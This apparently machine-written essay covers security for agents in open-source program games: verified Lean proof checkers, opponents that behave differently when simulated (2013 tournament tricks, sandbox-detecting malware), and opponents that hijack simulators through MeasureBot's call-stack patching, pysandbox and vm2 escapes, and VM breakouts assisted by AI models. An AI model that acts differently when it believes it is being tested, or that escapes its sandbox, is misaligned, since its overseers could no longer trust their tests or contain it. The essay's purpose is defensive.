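Breitner set up a public test site for Lean checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena, in January 2026. It compared five checkers in February and 36 by late November, including versions in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. Each checker receives exported proofs, so the tests don't cover metaprograms or any other step before export. The tests include 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject, 150 valid ones that it should accept, and 30 corner cases where either answer is fine. A checker may also decline a test, for example if it doesn't support some feature. The site ranks checkers first by wrongly accepted proofs, then by wrongly rejected ones, and then by speed, which suits an agent for which false acceptance is the worst error.

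Some tests reproduce old bugs. One, described on the Arena's *always-decline* page, contains a constant with the wrong number of universe levels, which used to corrupt the official kernel's memory. The official kernel now rejects all 97 invalid proofs, partly because its developers have fixed the bugs that the tests came from. Its perfect score is therefore little evidence about undiscovered bugs.

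Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine accept the same one, the test "rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested". Two pairs among the six have nearly the same name, so there are probably only four separate designs. Four designs with the same flaw still fit Knight and Leveson's result much better than they fit independent failures.

The Arena has also had to work without a written standard. In the launch discussion of *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) asked whether a checker should copy the official kernel, including its oddities. At launch, nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions. Nobody could prove False that way, but Chris Bailey added the missing check to match the official kernel. Writing the tests uncovered further issues in nanoda and lean4lean. Such corrections make the checkers more reliable, but they could also spread a mistake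 if the official kernel is wrong.

Another participant pointed out that the code a checker uses to read the export file must also be trusted, because it could change what a theorem means. Two kernels with different readers could each approve a different theorem from the same file, a problem called a parser differential. An agent should therefore reject any export file that is ambiguous or departs from the format.

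### Con-leche, con-ron and other verified checkers

One can also prove that a checker never accepts a contradiction, instead of comparing it with other checkers. In October 2026, de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* announced con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Breitner.

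The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, a mathematical structure in which all of them hold. False does not hold in any structure, so con-leche's algorithm cannot accept a proof of it. A wrong test for proofs or a skipped parameter, as in the bugs of July and August, would have made the consistency proof fail. Consistency is the right property to prove for an agent because a FairBot with a consistent formal system is already safe against every opponent that halts.

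Three assumptions remain:

- **The set theory is consistent.** Con-leche's proof takes this for granted. By Gödel's theorem any such proof has to assume something, and few mathematicians doubt this particular assumption.
- **The consistency proof is valid.** The official Lean kernel checked it, so a soundness bug there could in principle have let through a bad proof. Other kernels can recheck it, and the Arena includes a large export of con-leche among its tests, which nanoda accepts.
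- **The program runs as written.** A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could make con-leche return the wrong answer although its algorithm is correct.

Con-ron addresses the third assumption. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. Con-ron uses Rust's compiler and runtime instead of Lean's, and the same bug is unlikely to exist in both. Running both checkers therefore helps protect an agent against faults in either compiler or runtime. It gives little protection against a mistake in their common algorithm, but the algorithm's correctness proof addresses that.

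Verification has not made these kernels slow. Con-leche used 69% as many instructions as the official kernel to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and took about 100 seconds on eight threads. In the Arena's late-November results, con-leche used about half as many instructions as the official kernel, and con-ron used less than a third. Neither gave a wrong answer, but each declined nine tests, including one large real project. An agent that treats "declined" as "no" stays safe but makes some false rejections.

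Verification of lean4lean is less advanced. In *Lean4Lean*, a TYPES 2025 paper, Carneiro reports verifying parts of the checker and fixing a soundness bug he found in the process. The largest remaining gap was the theory of inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean* acknowledges that Carneiro derived lean4lean directly from the official C++ kernel. This makes it a poor second opinion, but verifying it is useful because a proof about it would also reveal much about the official kernel's design. De Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months of October.

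The proof for Candle also covers the machine code. Kumar built Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, with Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and Thomas Sewell. HOL Light is a proof assistant with a simpler logic than Lean's. They used a verified compiler and proved that the resulting machine code accepts only true theorems of that logic. Users therefore don't have to trust an unverified compiler, though they still depend on the hardware and operating system working correctly. Candle cannot read Lean proofs, so an agent that used it would reject opponents whose proofs were written for Lean.

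### Running every kernel at once

Lean 4.35.0, released in October 2026, includes the command `lake check`, which works inside a sandbox to export a project and recheck it with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, plus a version of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator. That version should stop if its memory is corrupted, instead of silently returning a wrong answer.

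The Arena figures below date from late November. The times are for Mathlib and are calculated from instruction counts at a fixed rate, so they can be compared with each other but are not actual waiting times.

| Kernel | What it has in common with another kernel | Valid proofs it rejected or declined, of 150 | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | – | 0 | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Separate design | 2 | 16.0 min |
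| lean4lean | Design of the official kernel | 7 | 40.3 min |
| con-leche | Lean's compiler and runtime | 6 | 17.0 min |
| con-ron | Algorithm of con-leche | 6 | 9.6 min |

All five rejected or declined every invalid proof. The hardened version has the same logic as the official kernel, and lean4lean follows that kernel closely, so the six runs in the table represent roughly three independent designs.

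Requiring every kernel to accept would also make the agent reject some cooperators. Lean4lean fails on different valid tests from the others, so 13 of the 150 valid tests are refused by at least one kernel. The agent would probably reject a smaller share of cooperators than that, because the Arena collects difficult cases and a certificate about a short program may contain none of them. An opponent can also run the same kernels before the game and rewrite a proof that one of them refuses.

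`lake check` is designed for people rechecking their own projects. An agent would still need comparator to compare the theorem it asked for with the one the opponent proved. De Moura also warns that the current method does not scale to the largest developments. Mathlib's export is already 5.9 gigabytes, and one Lean project now has over 50 million lines of code. He wants a compact binary format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

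### What a proof of correctness leaves out

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug, tested lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip and proved it correct. The main theorem states that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Gopinathan describes the test in the To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

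Gopinathan first removed the theorems and the documentation, so that the Claude agent doing the testing would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in huge numbers of altered files and watch for crashes. In about 19 hours they ran lean-zip 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the application's own code, but they did find two bugs:

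- **A buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.** The runtime adds a few bytes to the size that a program requests. If the request is close to the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wraps around to a very small one. The runtime then reserves a tiny block of memory, and the program can write far past its end. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had the bug.
- **A crash in the archive reader.** This part reads the headers of ZIP files, and the agents had proved nothing about it. It believed whatever size a file claimed to have, so a file of 156 bytes could make it ask for more memory than the machine had.

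Gopinathan compares this with CompCert, a verified C compiler. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it with random programs and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes.

The first bug matters more to someone building a proof checker, because con-leche and lean4lean run on the same runtime. Con-ron is meant to catch this kind of fault. The second bug is a failure to validate input, and a checker could have the same problem in the code that reads export files. The main theorem would not have covered the second bug, because it describes files that lean-zip has compressed itself, whereas an attacker sends files that no honest program would produce.

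The 105 million runs are good evidence that the verified code is free of ordinary memory errors. They would be much weaker evidence that it is free of soundness bugs, because a random change to a proof almost always produces something that any checker rejects.

### The dispute over stored proofs

Paulson thinks the search for second opinions starts from a bad design. In the 1970s Robin Milner devised a way to make a proof assistant safe without storing proofs. The program has a protected data type for theorems, and only the kernel's functions, one for each rule of logic, can create values of that type. Any value of this type must have come from valid steps, so the program doesn't need to record them. Isabelle and HOL Light work this way, while Lean and Rocq build a complete proof object that other programs can recheck.

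Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down, and in the Collatz case the spare didn't work either. He also argues that the practice causes the failures it is meant to guard against, because the logics that use proof objects tend to build complicated features, such as nested types and recursive functions, into the kernel. Isabelle derives these features from a few basic axioms outside its kernel. This takes much more work, but a mistake in that work cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though far fewer than "certain other systems".

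He claimed on July 30, 2026 that second checkers had never caught such an error. De Moura can point to the bugs that nanoda caught in August, and to the up-to-date copy that rejects the Collatz file. Lean (2026) had already argued in slides from June that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs "that neither would catch alone".

Nanoda would have rejected the false certificate, which is all an agent needs from a second checker. Paulson could reply that people found these bugs by searching the official kernel and only then tried the exploits on nanoda, so disagreement between checkers didn't reveal them. That matters more for judging how bugs are discovered than it does to an agent.

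Paulson's argument about the size of the kernel is stronger. The worst bugs of 2026 were in features that HOL Light keeps outside its kernel, and Lean's developers are moving toward his view. According to de Moura, Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels for Lean. Breitner has a checker that translates Lean's inductive types into simpler constructions before checking them.

But an agent needs stored proofs, because in Milner's design a proof from outside is a program that calls the kernel's functions, and checking it means running the opponent's code. A stored proof, or proof object, is data that the agent can inspect without running anything. Systems that follow Milner's design can also produce proof objects. HOL systems can record their steps in a common format called OpenTheory, and in 2020 Abrahamsson verified a checker for these records. Such a checker suits an agent well because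 it has a small kernel, reads inert certificates and comes with a proof of correctness. Its main drawback is that far more people and AI models now write proofs in Lean.

### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026, Max and Thomas bet on whether a false Lean proof can survive 48 hours of expert scrutiny. For a proof to count, at least two experienced Lean programmers must have examined and discussed it. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a theorem that does not mean what it appears to mean.

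Max, who has worked in both security and formal methods, points to the money going into training AI on proofs, and expects the resulting models to become good enough to deceive reviewers as well as the kernel. Max also cites Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. It exploits the physics of the chip, which no proof about a program covers.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, thinks reviewers have better tools than attackers. Lean makes it easy to write new tests for a suspicious file, and hostile metaprograms have to call a few unusual functions, which reviewers can search for. The export file also gives the attacker a narrow channel. Thomas worries most about a small exploit inside a very large proof, since a model can easily produce a proof with 100 million lines.

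An agent could guard against that by rejecting certificates above a certain size, but it could not ask experienced Lean users about anything that looked odd. Thomas also admits to having thought little about mistakes on the trusted side, where the person requesting the proof states the wrong theorem. For an agent, that person is its own author, and if the author makes this mistake, every kernel would correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

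## Opponents that can tell when they are being simulated

An agent that simulates its opponent relies on the opponent making the same move in the simulation as in the game. An opponent that can tell the two apart can cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the game. The simulating agent doesn't need a proof checker, so soundness bugs in one can't affect it.

### What a program can observe in theory

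The theory excludes opponents that can tell when they are being simulated by limiting what a program can observe. In the model that Cooper and colleagues use, a program's only inputs are the other programs' source code and a list of random numbers. The program has no clock and cannot examine the process it runs in. The ε-grounded FairBot runs the opponent with FairBot's own source as input, which the opponent also receives in the real game, so the opponent cannot tell the two runs apart.

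An opponent that cooperates equally often in both therefore earns most by always cooperating, as long as ε is small. Oesterheld proved more generally that any strategy for a repeated two-player game can be turned into a program of this kind if it reacts only to the opponent's last move. The program inherits the strategy's properties, such as how far an opponent can exploit it.

Cooper and colleagues extended the method to more players and longer memories. Their programs read the list of random numbers until they reach one below ε. If ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.04, the stopping number is 0.04. Three numbers come before it, so the program simulates all the players, including itself, on three shortened lists, which start at 0.31, 0.88 and 0.04. A program whose list starts with a stopping number moves without simulating anyone. Each simulated program has fewer numbers before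 the stopping number than its simulator, so the process ends.

A program that receives 0.88, 0.04 and so on cannot tell whether this is its list for the real game or the rest of a longer list. Cooper and colleagues compare this to a repeated game that may end after any round, so the players never know whether they are in the last round.

If all players receive the same random list, these programs can sustain nearly every outcome that Tennenholtz achieved with text comparison. They have to store the results of earlier simulations, because otherwise their expected running time is infinite when ε is small.

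Players may also have private random numbers, which could make a simulation misleading. The simulator therefore flags any program that reads them, so that the others can punish it. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide in every case whether a move depends on the private numbers, so the simulator also flags programs that read them harmlessly.

### Profitable defection without a leak

Without a shared list, an opponent in a game of three or more players can sometimes profit even if it cannot detect simulations. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who divide 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. Pirate 1 can defect and take 14 unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9.

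Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one chain of simulations. The other two programs simulate pirate 1 with their own random numbers. Each simulation produces a defection with probability at most 3/4, and the two don't necessarily do so on the same occasions, so both programs hire lawyers with probability at most 9/16. When both do, pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise it averages 13, which makes 10.75 overall. If the others punished by defecting instead, pirate 1 would still average 10.66, more than the 10 it gets for cooperating.

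Oesterheld explains in the interview with Filan that one player's simulation may show everybody joining in a punishment while another player's shows everybody cooperating, and both then act on events that never happened. Cooper and colleagues proved that no set of purely simulation-based programs can secure full cooperation among the pirates without shared random numbers. This problem doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma because punishing a defector there doesn't require two players to act together.

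### What a leak is worth

Real programs can often observe more than the theory allows. Suppose an opponent always defects in the real game but cooperates with probability *d* when an agent simulates it. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability *c* = ε + (1 − ε)*d*, and the opponent earns 1 + 2*c* on average. At ε = 0.1:

| Opponent cooperates in simulations (*d*) | FairBot cooperates (*c*) | Opponent earns | FairBot earns |
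|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.325 | 1.65 | 0.675 |
| 44.4% | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.775 | 2.55 | 0.225 |
| Always | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

Honest cooperation would earn the opponent 2 points, so the opponent does better by cheating once *d* exceeds about 0.44. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises this threshold only to 0.495, and no smaller ε raises it above one half.

An opponent can exploit a much weaker signal by cooperating by default and defecting only when it sees some sign that the game is real. If the sign appears in a fraction *r* of real games and a fraction *s* of simulations, the opponent earns 2 + *r* − 2(1 − ε)*s*. At ε = 0.1, this beats honest cooperation whenever the sign is more than 1.8 times as common in real games as in simulations. For example, a sign that appears in 2% of real games and 1% of simulations earns the opponent 2.002 points, compared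 with 2 for honest cooperation. If the sign never appears in simulations, defecting on it raises the opponent's payoff however rare the sign is. An agent's author therefore has to consider unreliable leaks as well as reliable ones.

### Signals in the 2013 tournament

Entrants in the 2013 tournament used or proposed several ways to detect simulation:

| Signal | Who used or proposed it | Result |
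|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Quinn's entry checked whether its own pause had really taken place | Never triggered |
| Call depth | Participants discussed measuring how deeply the running functions were nested | No entrant reported a gain |
| Altered or wrapped source | Participants pointed out that a program given its own source could check it for changes | The organizer did not supply programs with their own source |
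| Size of the opponent's source | BloodyShrimp's entry | 34 points, joint fourth of 21 |
| Failure to reproduce oneself | selbram's entry | 34 points, joint fourth of 21 |

The last two signals arose from the way programs copied themselves. To test how an opponent would treat it, a program had to generate its own source with a quine and pass it to the opponent. One entrant explained in the comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* that the first copy usually differed from the original text, while all later copies were identical to the first. A program that received the original was therefore probably in the real game, and one that received a copy was in a simulation.

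Selbram's entry cooperated only with programs that could reproduce their own text exactly. Selbram meant this check to screen out programs that did not really simulate their opponents, but it also distinguished originals from copies. This seems to have misled HonoreDB's entry. When that entry simulated selbram's program, it supplied a copy of itself, which passed the check, so selbram's program cooperated. In the real game, selbram's program received the original and defected.

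The check gained selbram little else. The entry defected against every opponent in the official run. One participant examined the programs that had cooperated with it and found that all but two would also have cooperated with a program that simply defected. One of those two moved at random, so the check deceived only HonoreDB's entry.

BloodyShrimp's entry recorded the length of the opponent's source and defected if the length changed further down the chain of simulations, since a change suggested that the chain had started from an original. Most of the trick's successes were against simple programs that tested how an opponent treated a CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although BloodyShrimp had expected it to work against elaborate simulators. The trick also led to some mutual defections.

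Quinn had heard that some players might delete pauses from an opponent's code before running it, so Quinn's entry paused for nine seconds before defecting and checked the clock to see whether the pause had happened. Nobody had deleted any pauses, so the check was useless. The entry still had the best average when a participant reran the tournament 100 times, probably because it defected against everyone except CooperateBots and because its pause made some rivals time out.

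The top three entries in the official run used no signals. They ignored their opponents' source and moved at random, so an entry could cooperate when simulated and then defect in the actual game. Each pair played only one game, so luck mattered a great deal, and in the reruns these entries came third, sixth and seventh.

### Malware that checks for a sandbox

Some malware uses the same kind of trick. Security companies run suspicious files in a sandbox to see what they do, so the malware first looks for signs of a sandbox, such as the device names of a virtual machine, an attached debugger or a mouse that never moves, and does nothing harmful if it finds any. Some malware waits for the analysis to end. Sandboxes may respond by skipping the wait, and some malware then compares clocks to check whether time has really passed, much as Quinn's entry did.

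Malware writers usually have to guess which sandbox their code will run in. In a program game, the opponent receives the agent's source code, including the code that sets up the simulation, so the opponent's author can look in advance for differences between the simulation and the real game.

### Making the test look like the game

The most direct defence is to run the opponent in the same environment the game uses. One commenter on the 2013 results was surprised that so few entries had interpreted their opponents inside a cleaned-up environment. Doing so would probably have defeated several ways of detecting nested calls, though it would have taken a lot of programming and running time. Replacing parts of the environment can also go wrong. The participant nshepperd wrote a substitute for `eval`, the Scheme function that runs code, but left out an optional setting, so the entry crashed whenever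 it simulated a program that used `eval`.

An organizer could avoid such mismatches by giving agents the same function for running programs that it uses in the real game. Even then, an agent with 10 seconds to run cannot give a simulated opponent the full 10 seconds that the opponent has in the game, so an opponent that uses nearly all its time would still run differently in simulation.

**A virtual clock** hides how much time has really passed. When the simulated opponent pauses for nine seconds, the agent moves a fake clock forward by nine seconds and continues the simulation at once. This would have fooled Quinn's check. But the 2013 rules allowed threads, which let a program do several things at once, so an opponent could have one thread pause while another counted. If the counter had hardly moved when the pause ended, the clock was fake. One participant later proposed banning both timing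 and threads, which would leave the agent no clock to imitate.

A **random seed** is the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers. An agent that uses the same seed in every simulation makes its tests repeatable, but the opponent can read the seed in the agent's source and cooperate whenever it recognizes the resulting numbers. Using a fresh seed each time prevents this, but the agent then sees only one sample of what the opponent might do. A shared list of random numbers, as in Cooper and colleagues' model, would solve both problems if everyone used it in the same way. Filan points out that the world has many public sources of randomness and no obvious rule for choosing one. If players choose different sources, they have no shared numbers.

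Repeated simulation makes up for some of the uncertainty. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulated player returns $4. Player 2 can earn $2.25 on average by keeping everything a quarter of the time, compared with $2 for always returning $4. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and sends the money only when both return $4, player 2 cannot average more than $2.

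Running several independent simulations also works against an imperfect detector in the prisoner's dilemma. At ε = 0.1, an opponent that always defects in the game and cooperates in 70% of simulations earns 2.46 points against an agent that runs one simulation, 2.08 against one that runs two and 1.82 against one that runs three. The method fails if the opponent's signal is the same in every simulation, as with a faulty clock. It also multiplies the computation when the opponent simulates too, unless the agent runs all its simulations on shorter random lists than its own.

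Before the 2013 tournament, a participant proposed detecting an opponent that recognizes its own text by rewriting its code in two different ways and letting the two versions play each other. If they defected, the opponent was probably comparing source texts and only pretending to be fair. The test also rejects honest CliqueBots, because their rewritten versions no longer match. It fails if a program can check whether someone has altered it, so Alex Mennen kept the rule that programs had to use quines. Those quines produced the telltale copies that selbram's and BloodyShrimp's entries detected.

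### Tests that use a stand-in

Some agents test how the opponent treats a simpler program instead of how it treats the agent itself. This saves time, since a CooperateBot never simulates anyone. But the opponent then doesn't have to detect the simulation, because it can see that it is playing a different program. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, gives an example. The agent cooperates if the opponent cooperates with a CooperateBot, and this opponent defeats it:

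```
Trickster(opponent):
    try:
        return run(opponent, nothing)
    if that crashes:
        return D
```

A CooperateBot ignores its input, so it returns C even when it receives nothing, and Trickster cooperates with it. The agent tries to run its input as a program, so it crashes when it receives nothing, and Trickster defects. HonoreDB's entry used a disguised defector as its stand-in, which makes recognition harder, but an opponent can still compare any stand-in with the agent's real source. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this weakness because it always tests the opponent against FairBot itself.

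The same post also describes an agent that does not run its opponent. The agent edits the opponent's code, replacing each simulation of the agent with the answer C, and cooperates if the edited code can no longer return D. An ε-grounded FairBot passes, since it returns D only when a simulation returns D. But the agent rejects copies of itself, because they analyse their opponents without simulating them. There is then nothing to replace, and the analysis reaches no conclusion.

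Oesterheld describes a way to make the real game look like a test, which would give opponents a reason to cooperate even with a CooperateBot. A player chooses at random from a series of programs. The first is a CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third tests how opponents treat the second, and so on. An opponent that meets the CooperateBot cannot tell whether it is in the real game or in a test run by the second program. This deters defection only if the opponent's author thinks such a series is likely. Oesterheld guesses that about 30% of the entries in a typical tournament don't work as intended, and says that entrants there should mostly try to exploit CooperateBots.

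## Opponents that take control of the interpreter

An opponent that cooperates in simulations but defects in the game misleads the agent only about the opponent's own move. An opponent that runs inside the agent's process may also be able to change the agent's move directly and read or alter anything else the process can reach.

A recognizer that only reads the opponent's source code treats it as data, so an attacker needs a flaw in the parser or proof checker to take control. A simulator runs the opponent's code by design. If it does so in the agent's own process, that code shares memory with the agent's variables and functions, and the programming language may offer official ways to access them.

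RaterBot, a cautious entry in the 2020 tournament, estimated how aggressive its opponents were by counting the 2s and 3s in their source code, without running it. An opponent could have misled RaterBot by writing extra digits in a comment, but could not have tampered with RaterBot itself.

### MeasureBot and AbstractSpyTreeBot

The participant Zack M. Davis wrote a simulator called AbstractSpyTreeBot and published its code a week before entries closed. The simulator created a copy of its opponent inside its own process, ran the copy to get its next move, and chose its own move accordingly. Another participant, Measure, wrote MeasureBot to exploit this.

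The attack used the call stack. When one function calls another, the computer keeps a record of the first function and its variables, so that it can return there afterwards. Python lets a running program examine these records. During a simulation they looked like this:

| Active call | What its record gave access to |
|---|---|
| The game engine, asking for a move | The engine's variables |
| AbstractSpyTreeBot's move function | The AbstractSpyTreeBot object that was playing the game |
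| MeasureBot's start-up code | MeasureBot's own variables |

MeasureBot searched the call stack from the bottom up, one call at a time, for an object other than itself that had a function named "move". It replaced that function with one that always returned 0. MeasureBot did this as soon as the simulator created a copy of it, before the copy had made a move. It also suppressed any errors so that the simulator would not detect a failed attempt.

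AbstractSpyTreeBot screened source code before running it. One of the words it screened for was `globals`, the Python function that gives access to a program's global variables. MeasureBot assembled this name from seven single letters while it ran. *The Darwin Game* reproduces a comment from MeasureBot's code explaining that this was to "avoid saying the g-word".

A bot can play 5 every turn against an opponent that always plays 0, which earns it 500 points over 100 turns. The true score would have been slightly lower than the 500 to 0 that a reader gave when commenting on the opening rounds, because the simulated copy of MeasureBot could not signal to the real one that the attack had worked. The real MeasureBot therefore played normally until it detected the zeros.

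No one observed that score either, because the run under discussion was the unofficial one without AbstractSpyTreeBot. MeasureBot still rose to the top of the pool in those rounds, so its early lead must have come from its play against other bots. The better evidence for the attack is Measure's earlier test in a private copy of the tournament, where it worked against AbstractSpyTreeBot.

Multicore's limit of two opening parentheses was a stricter screen. According to *The Darwin Game*, Multicore suspected that hostile code could still get through it but had told nobody about the rule. The suspicion was reasonable, because Python has ways to call a function without parentheses. An agent can't rely on such a secret if its opponents' authors can read its code in advance.

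### Sandboxes inside a language

An agent could remove the dangerous features from the language before running anything, instead of searching the source for dangerous words. Victor Stinner, a developer of Python, spent three years on pysandbox, a sandbox of this kind, and gave it up in 2013 as "broken by design".

Python has many features for examining a running program, and code could use any of them to escape its restrictions. Its standard interpreter also contains a lot of C code, where a single memory error can defeat every restriction written in Python. Stinner kept blocking features as people found new escapes, until ordinary programs no longer worked. Programs could not even delete an entry from a dictionary, one of Python's basic data types. Stinner advised putting the whole Python interpreter inside a sandbox provided by the operating system.

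The JavaScript library vm2 had a similar history with far more users. It ran untrusted code in the same process as the main program and wrapped every object that passed between them. Untrusted code that obtained a single unwrapped object, such as an error message created by the main program, could use it to reach the functions for reading files and starting other programs. Researchers found several such objects, and each repair closed one route without changing the design. The maintainers repaired three critical escapes in April 2023, and in July they discontinued the library and recommended one that gives untrusted code separate memory. Patrik Šimek, who created vm2, later resumed work on it. In January 2026 he had to fix another critical escape and warned that people would probably find more.

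### Microsoft's antivirus engine in 2017

Much like a simulator, an antivirus program has to find out what files from strangers would do. Microsoft's antivirus engine, which came with Windows, contained its own JavaScript interpreter and ran suspicious scripts in it to see how they behaved. The engine had the highest privileges on the machine and ran without a sandbox.

In May 2017 Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich of Google's Project Zero found that this interpreter did not always check what type of value a script had given it. A script could exploit this flaw to corrupt the engine's memory and take over the computer. The engine scanned incoming email automatically, so an attacker could attack a computer by sending an email, even if the victim never opened anything.

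Microsoft distributed a repaired engine within about three days. The same month, Ormandy reported a second flaw that is even more relevant to simulation. The engine also had an emulator for ordinary Windows programs, and the emulated program could call a function that sent commands to the emulator itself. Microsoft fixed that too, and in October 2018 it made the engine able to run in a sandbox to limit what an attacker could gain from another such flaw.

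An agent's author could easily repeat the mistake, because an agent needs access to its keys and accounts to do its job. If the agent simulates opponents in the same process, they get that access too.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a program format designed to run untrusted code. A WebAssembly program gets one block of memory and a list of functions it may call, and it has no instruction for looking at anything else. MeasureBot's search could not be written in WebAssembly, because a program cannot examine the records of the calls above it on the stack.

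The restriction holds only if the software that runs the program enforces it. Most of this software translates WebAssembly into machine code for speed, and the translation can contain errors. In March 2023, Wasmtime's developers announced that the compiler in their widely used runtime sometimes merged two steps of an address calculation into one instruction on common Intel and AMD processors. The merged instruction could produce larger addresses than WebAssembly allows, so a program could read and write memory up to about 34 gigabytes away from its own block, where the host or another customer's program might keep data. The developers fixed the error by removing the merging step from the compiler.

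The dangerous code was there to save time, as with Lean's remembered equalities and the eBPF verifier's skipped paths. A program in a simple game seldom needs that speed, so an agent could use a plain interpreter that runs one instruction at a time and has no such compiler.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine separates programs more thoroughly. The untrusted program, called the guest, runs on a simulated computer with its own operating system and shares only the hardware and a thin layer of software with the host. Cloud companies use virtual machines to keep customers' programs apart.

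Vercel (2026), a cloud company that sells sandboxes for code written by AI agents, describes a design of this kind. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine run by Firecracker, an open-source program from Amazon. The virtual machine holds a container, a lighter form of separation in which programs share one operating system. Vercel does not count the container as a security boundary, and assumes that the customer's code is hostile and fully controls the virtual machine. A firewall on the host, out of the virtual machine's reach, filters network traffic. In August 2026 Vercel offered rewards for breaking out, up to $50,000 per report and $1 million in total.

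Within three days Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai had found a way to attack the host. *PwnEscape* (Yibelo, 2026) explains that the flaw was in the host's ordinary networking code, not in Firecracker or the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Network packets carry a checksum, a number for detecting transmission errors. Linux often postpones calculating it and records where in the packet to write it. Here the guest supplied that location. The host checked the packet's header and later wrote the checksum at the guest's chosen location, which could be inside the header. Other code then relied on the altered header and copied unrelated host memory into the outgoing packet.

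On Vercel's live service, each packet could carry about 32 bytes of the host's memory, and the guest could send any number of packets. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Yibelo also crashed the host and gained administrator control of it, but only on pwn.ai's own machines, which matched Vercel's. Vercel said no report in the challenge had shown anyone reading customers' files or secrets.

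The Linux developers added a check that the note does not point into the header, and applied it in five places. Blanco (2026) reports in *PwnEscape* that the fix reached the main version of Linux on October 14. Blanco also reports that the Linux maintainers rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, while the distribution Ubuntu listed it as medium. An agent that installed only urgent updates might have stayed vulnerable on Ubuntu. The programmer who wrote the fix called it partial, because a fuller check would examine packets when they first arrive.

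Two more results followed in November. In *Firecracker VM Escape* (2026), Yibelo used the same flaw to take administrator control of a host from inside a Firecracker virtual machine. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes a separate flaw that researchers used to read 127 gigabytes of a host's memory at the cloud company DigitalOcean. That flaw affected AMD machines with nested virtualization, which runs one virtual machine inside another.

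Breaking out of a virtual machine is still far harder than what Measure did in 2020, but AI models have made it easier. Yibelo's team used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reasoning. Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had used an openly available model to attack the sandbox. That model did not escape, but it mapped the guest's operating system and wrote its own tool for finding bugs.

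### A separate process without privileges

The easiest way to improve AbstractSpyTreeBot is to run the opponent in a separate process. The operating system gives each process its own memory, so MeasureBot's search up the call stack would have ended at the start of its own process, and it would have found nothing to replace. The agent can also block the opponent's process from opening files, using the network or starting other programs, since an opponent needs none of these to choose between C and D.

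Web browsers use this method for every page they show. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day One Results* (2026) reports that a researcher at the May 2026 hacking contest still escaped the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser by combining four bugs. The organizers paid $523,000 for 24 new flaws that day, an average of nearly $22,000 each. An attack that costs that much is not worth making for one extra point in a tournament, but it could be worth making against an agent that controls a large fund.

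Once a flaw is public, an attacker no longer has to pay for it. On April 29, 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a bug that let a Linux user without special rights take control of the machine. The next day, Flashbots, a company that runs traders' programs on its machines, found that it was using a vulnerable version of Linux. According to its *Flashbox Incident Report* (2026), Flashbots stopped sending data to those machines until the traders had moved to a repaired version. An agent should likewise stop simulating strangers when it learns of such a flaw, so somebody has to watch for new disclosures on its behalf.

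E2B, another company that sells sandboxes, argues in *Not affected by Copy Fail* for giving each program its own virtual machine. Processes and containers on one machine share a copy of the operating system, so a bug in it exposes all of them. The post advertises E2B's own product, but its argument is correct for Copy Fail. E2B was too confident in claiming that an attacker would also need a way out of Firecracker. Six months later, Yibelo got out through the host's networking code instead.

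### A result of one bit

However strong the wall around the opponent is, something has to come back through it. If the agent accepts a complicated answer, such as a Python object or a log of the simulation, it has to parse data that the opponent's author may have written. Python's standard format for saving objects can even run code when a program loads it. In the prisoner's dilemma the agent needs only one bit, C or D:

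```
BoxedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    box = new_sandbox()          # no files, keys or network
    answer = first byte that run(opponent, my_source) sends from box
    destroy(box)
    if answer == "C":
        return C
    return D
```

The agent reads a single byte and compares it with one letter. Anything else counts as D. An opponent that has taken over everything inside the sandbox can influence the agent only by choosing which of two known branches the agent takes. The opponent cannot replace the agent's move function or make the agent send money somewhere.

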